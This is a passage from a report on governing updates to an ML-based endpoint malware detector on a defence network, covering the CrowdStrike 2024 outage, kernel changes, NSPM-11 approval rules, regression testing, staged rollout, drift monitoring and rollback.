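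The AI models did not cause the crash, since the file contained only behaviour rules. But the case shows why a purchaser cannot ignore small content updates, even when the agent is certified. CrowdStrike puts each Windows agent through a Microsoft certification programme, whose tests use the content files current at the time. The February agent could pass because the rule that would crash it did not exist yet.

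CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made the agent check the length of the list before reading from it. It now tests every new set of rules, releases content to successively larger groups of computers, and lets customers choose where and when to install it. The last change matters most to a defence network, because operators can try new content on their own test machines first. A single test workstation would probably have revealed the July fault, since the agent crashed the next time Windows reported the kind of activity the rule covered.

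### Moving security products out of the Windows kernel

In response, Microsoft set out to reduce the damage that a faulty security product can do. It met security vendors in September 2024. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reported plans for a private preview of a new Windows endpoint security platform. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, the platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026.

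With the new platform, Windows monitors activity in the kernel and notifies the security product, which runs outside the kernel as an ordinary program. The product can then have Windows block the activity. The first release covers files, processes, the registry (the Windows settings database) and the Object Manager, which tracks system resources. Windows has recovery mechanisms intended to restore the computer if a product or one of its rules causes problems during startup.

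Under Microsoft's timetable, Sophos will adopt the platform in late 2026, ESET in February 2027 and CrowdStrike in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft's own Defender will have only a preview. Vendors that adopt the platform may still keep some kernel code. CrowdStrike's technology chief said it would "augment" the company's kernel-level protection. Sophos has described five kernel drivers in its Windows product, including two that intercept network traffic, a function Microsoft does not mention in its summary of the first release.

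IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* points out that a security product outside the kernel can still freeze, slow the computer or apply the wrong rules. A bad rule could still quarantine a mission-critical program on all 50,000 workstations. Moving the product out of the kernel also changes its defences against an intruder, because Windows takes over work that the vendor's driver used to do. The assessor should treat the move as a major program update and repeat the tests in which a red team tries to stop the agent.

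### Whether NSPM-11 covers routine updates

Under NSPM-11's assurance clause, no company or adversary may have the capability to "materially modify" a mission system without the government's knowledge and approval. How many detector updates need approval depends on the meaning of "materially", which the White House did not define.

On the broadest reading of the clause, every update needs approval. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* summarises the clause this way, leaving out "materially". Even a daily signature file would need approval if the whole product counts as an AI system. This reading is hard to defend because it gives "materially" no purpose.

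A narrower reading would require approval only for updates that noticeably change the detector's function or performance. New signatures for ten malicious files would not need approval, but a retrained model that doubled false alarms would. However, nobody knows an update's effect before testing it, so if only the vendor tests it, the vendor also decides whether it needs government approval.

The wording fits a third reading better. The clause concerns the capability to make a material change, so the size of any one update doesn't matter. A vendor that can install any model on the workstations has that capability, even if it has only sent minor improvements. An update server controlled by the network's operators would remove that capability. The memorandum also doesn't require separate approval for each change, so an agency could plausibly approve a class of updates in advance.

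The clause also covers the capability to disable or degrade a system. The July 2024 file contained only two new rules, so it might not count as a material modification, but it disabled computers. An agency that exempts small updates from approval still needs protection against faulty ones.

Official guidance may settle what counts as a material change, most likely in the policy on AI in national security systems or the standard test methods that NSPM-11 ordered. The test methods must cover the "sustainment" of high-security AI systems, which should include updates. Whatever the guidance says, the contract should define a material change, for example as any change to the model file, the feature-extraction code or the sources of training data.

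### Approving each update or the supplier's process

An agency can test and approve every update itself, or it can examine how the supplier builds, tests and releases updates and then accept what that process produces. Approving each update gives stronger protection, because the network's engineers test the actual file with their own software. But updates can arrive several times a day, and staff who must approve hundreds of files a month will soon approve them without checking them.

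Approving the update process is faster than approving each updated model, and it lets the assessor check things that cannot be seen in a finished file, such as who can sign a model. However, a process that looks sound can still fail. CrowdStrike released a faulty update in July 2024 despite having automated tests, a stress test and a validation program, all of which an auditor might well have approved.

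Isolated classified networks make the choice harder. Someone has to download each update outside, check its signature, transfer it through a guarded connection or on approved media, and test it again inside. Meanwhile, the detector cannot query the vendor's cloud about new malware, so delay is riskier than on an ordinary network. The supplier's staged release also provides less reassurance, because no computer in its early groups runs the software that exists only on the isolated network.

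It makes sense to handle each kind of update differently. For detection content, the agency can approve the supplier's process and hold each file on test machines for a few hours. It can approve models and programs one at a time. Operators should record how long each step takes, from the supplier's release to installation on the last workstation, because approval may account for only part of the delay.

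### What a 14-day delay costs

Suppose the vendor releases a better model and the illustrative network holds it for 14 days. The network receives 100 malicious files in a 30-day month, spread evenly, and 10% come from families that appeared after the old model's training. The old model catches 50% of those and the new one 90%, with the same false-alarm rate. The two models do equally well on all other malware, and no other layer catches what they miss. The delay then adds this many missed files:

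100 × 14/30 × 0.10 × (0.90 − 0.50) ≈ 1.9

If the files arrive independently, the chance of at least one extra miss is about 85%. If the vendor releases a comparable model every month and the network holds each one for 14 days, the delays add about 22 misses a year. The 10%, 50% and 90% are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If only 2% of malicious files came from new families, each delay would add about 0.4 misses. A single large attack could cause far more misses than the average.

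Signatures can reduce the exposure. If the network accepts new signatures within a day, and they catch half of the files the old model would miss, the 1.9 falls to about one. The vendor has probably never seen malware that an intelligence service wrote for this network alone, so the new model may be no better than the old one at catching it, and the delay may not increase the exposure to it.

Most of the 14 days is also avoidable. Testing 300,000 benign files takes 25 minutes at the 200 files a second that Canale measured for a static model. At a false-alarm rate of 0.03%, analysts would have 90 flagged files to examine, which is less than a day's work for a team that can handle 100 a day. A prepared team could probably approve the new model in two or three days, unless the model needs a new evasion test or backdoor examination.

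### Testing a new version and releasing it in stages

Before release, the assessor runs the old and new versions on a regression set, a fixed collection of files with known labels. The assessor should compare the results file by file, because a higher total can hide new misses. For example, if the old model catches 1,900 of 2,000 malicious files and the new one catches 1,920, the new model may catch 60 more files but miss 40 that the old one caught. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) calls such misses a "security regression" and warns that attackers can reuse old malware or change it slightly. The assessor should examine each of the 40 and normally reject a model that misses malware from an earlier attack on this network.

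The assessor should compare results on the benign half of the set in the same way, because a model that raises 90 false alarms both before and after an update may be flagging different files, and one of the newly flagged files may be a mission program. A fixed set becomes outdated, so the assessor should also test recent files and report those results separately. The vendor should not receive either set of files, because it could train the next model on them.

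Testers can use a private set of altered malware to check whether the new model still resists known ways of evading the old one. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) found in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* that a model can become more resistant on average and still lose resistance on particular inputs. Their experiments used image classifiers, but malware detectors could plausibly have the same problem. They prepared new attacks against each model, which is a more demanding test than replaying old files. Replaying the private set takes minutes, so it suits every update. A red team should also prepare new attacks against the updated model after any large change, and at least once a year.

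The operators then release the update in stages, for example to 500 workstations, then 5,000, then the rest. If a fault crashes 1% of computers, the first group has a 99% chance of including at least one that crashes. That group should include every workstation model and the network's unusual software. A rise in false alarms takes longer to notice. At a rate of 0.03%, 500 workstations produce about one false alarm a day, so it could take several days to notice that the rate had tripled. With 5,000 workstations, the increase from about 10 a day to 30 would be obvious within a day or two.

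Only the tests on known malware can reveal a drop in detection, because the 500 workstations in a staged release together receive about one malicious file a month.

### Watching for drift and missed malware

After release, operators rarely learn the correct labels in time to track the detector's error rate. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) gives this delay as the reason error-rate monitoring is of limited use for malware. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) tests methods that compare new data with old data and need no labels.

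Operators can do something similar by plotting each day's scores. If the share of files that score between 0.01 and 0.99 rises from 2% to 6%, the cause is more likely to be new benign software or a broken feature extractor than a change in the malware. Malware is so rare on this network that even a complete change in it would barely change the totals. New benign software and a broken feature extractor can each cause thousands of false alarms.

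Finding unfamiliar malware requires a method that examines files one by one. Alharbi and Syed describe several, including CADE, which flags files that differ from the training data and explains what is new about them. CADE trains a neural network to place files of the same class close together, and treats a file that lands far from every class as unfamiliar. If such a method flagged only 0.1% of the files on the computer network, analysts would receive 10,000 a month, more than three times what they can handle. The method is better used to choose which files go to the sandbox or to an analyst first. CADE may also overlook malware that an attacker has altered to resemble benign software, because the altered file could land among the benign ones.

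Rescanning old files gives more direct evidence of missed malware. At 200 files a second, a new static model can rescan a month's 10 million files in about 14 hours. Analysts need to examine only the files whose label has changed to malicious, although this will not find malware that both models miss. Each confirmed case shows when the malware arrived and how long it went unnoticed, and may reveal an intruder still on the network.

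### Returning to an earlier version

A rollback has to restore the old model together with its threshold, feature-extraction code and detection content, because a model can give meaningless scores when the code that computes its inputs has changed. Operators should practise rollbacks on real workstations and time them. They also need a way to repair a computer that will not start, since it cannot download the correction. Many of the computers that crashed in July 2024 needed manual repair.

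Rollback also creates a risk, because an intruder could restore an old model with a known weakness and its signature would still be valid. The update server should offer only the versions that the assessor has approved for rollback, and the attestation verifier should raise an alert when a workstation loads any other version.

### When the official should decide again

An official cannot approve every signature file, so the authorisation should state in advance which changes it covers. The limits below are suggestions for the illustrative network.

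| Event | Who decides |
|---|---|
| New detection content passes its tests on the network's own machines | Operators, who record the change |
| The threshold moves within the authorised range | Head of the analyst team |
| A retrained model has the same design and data sources and meets every limit | Assessor, who informs the official |
| A model exceeds the 0.03% false-alarm limit or misses malware from an earlier attack, but the network urgently needs it | Authorising official |
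| The vendor introduces a new type of model, new features, a new source of training data or a language model | Authorising official, after new tests |
| The product moves out of the kernel or starts to depend on a cloud service | Authorising official, after new host tests |
| The supplier changes owner, or an unapproved model reaches a workstation | Authorising official, at once, with the option of suspending the product |
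| The approved model is more than six months old | Authorising official, who reviews whether the delay is still justified |

Small changes can add up without triggering any of these reviews. If the rules allow each update to lower the detection rate by half a percentage point, ten updates could take it from 95% to 90%. The assessor should therefore compare every new model with both the one it replaces and the one the official originally authorised.
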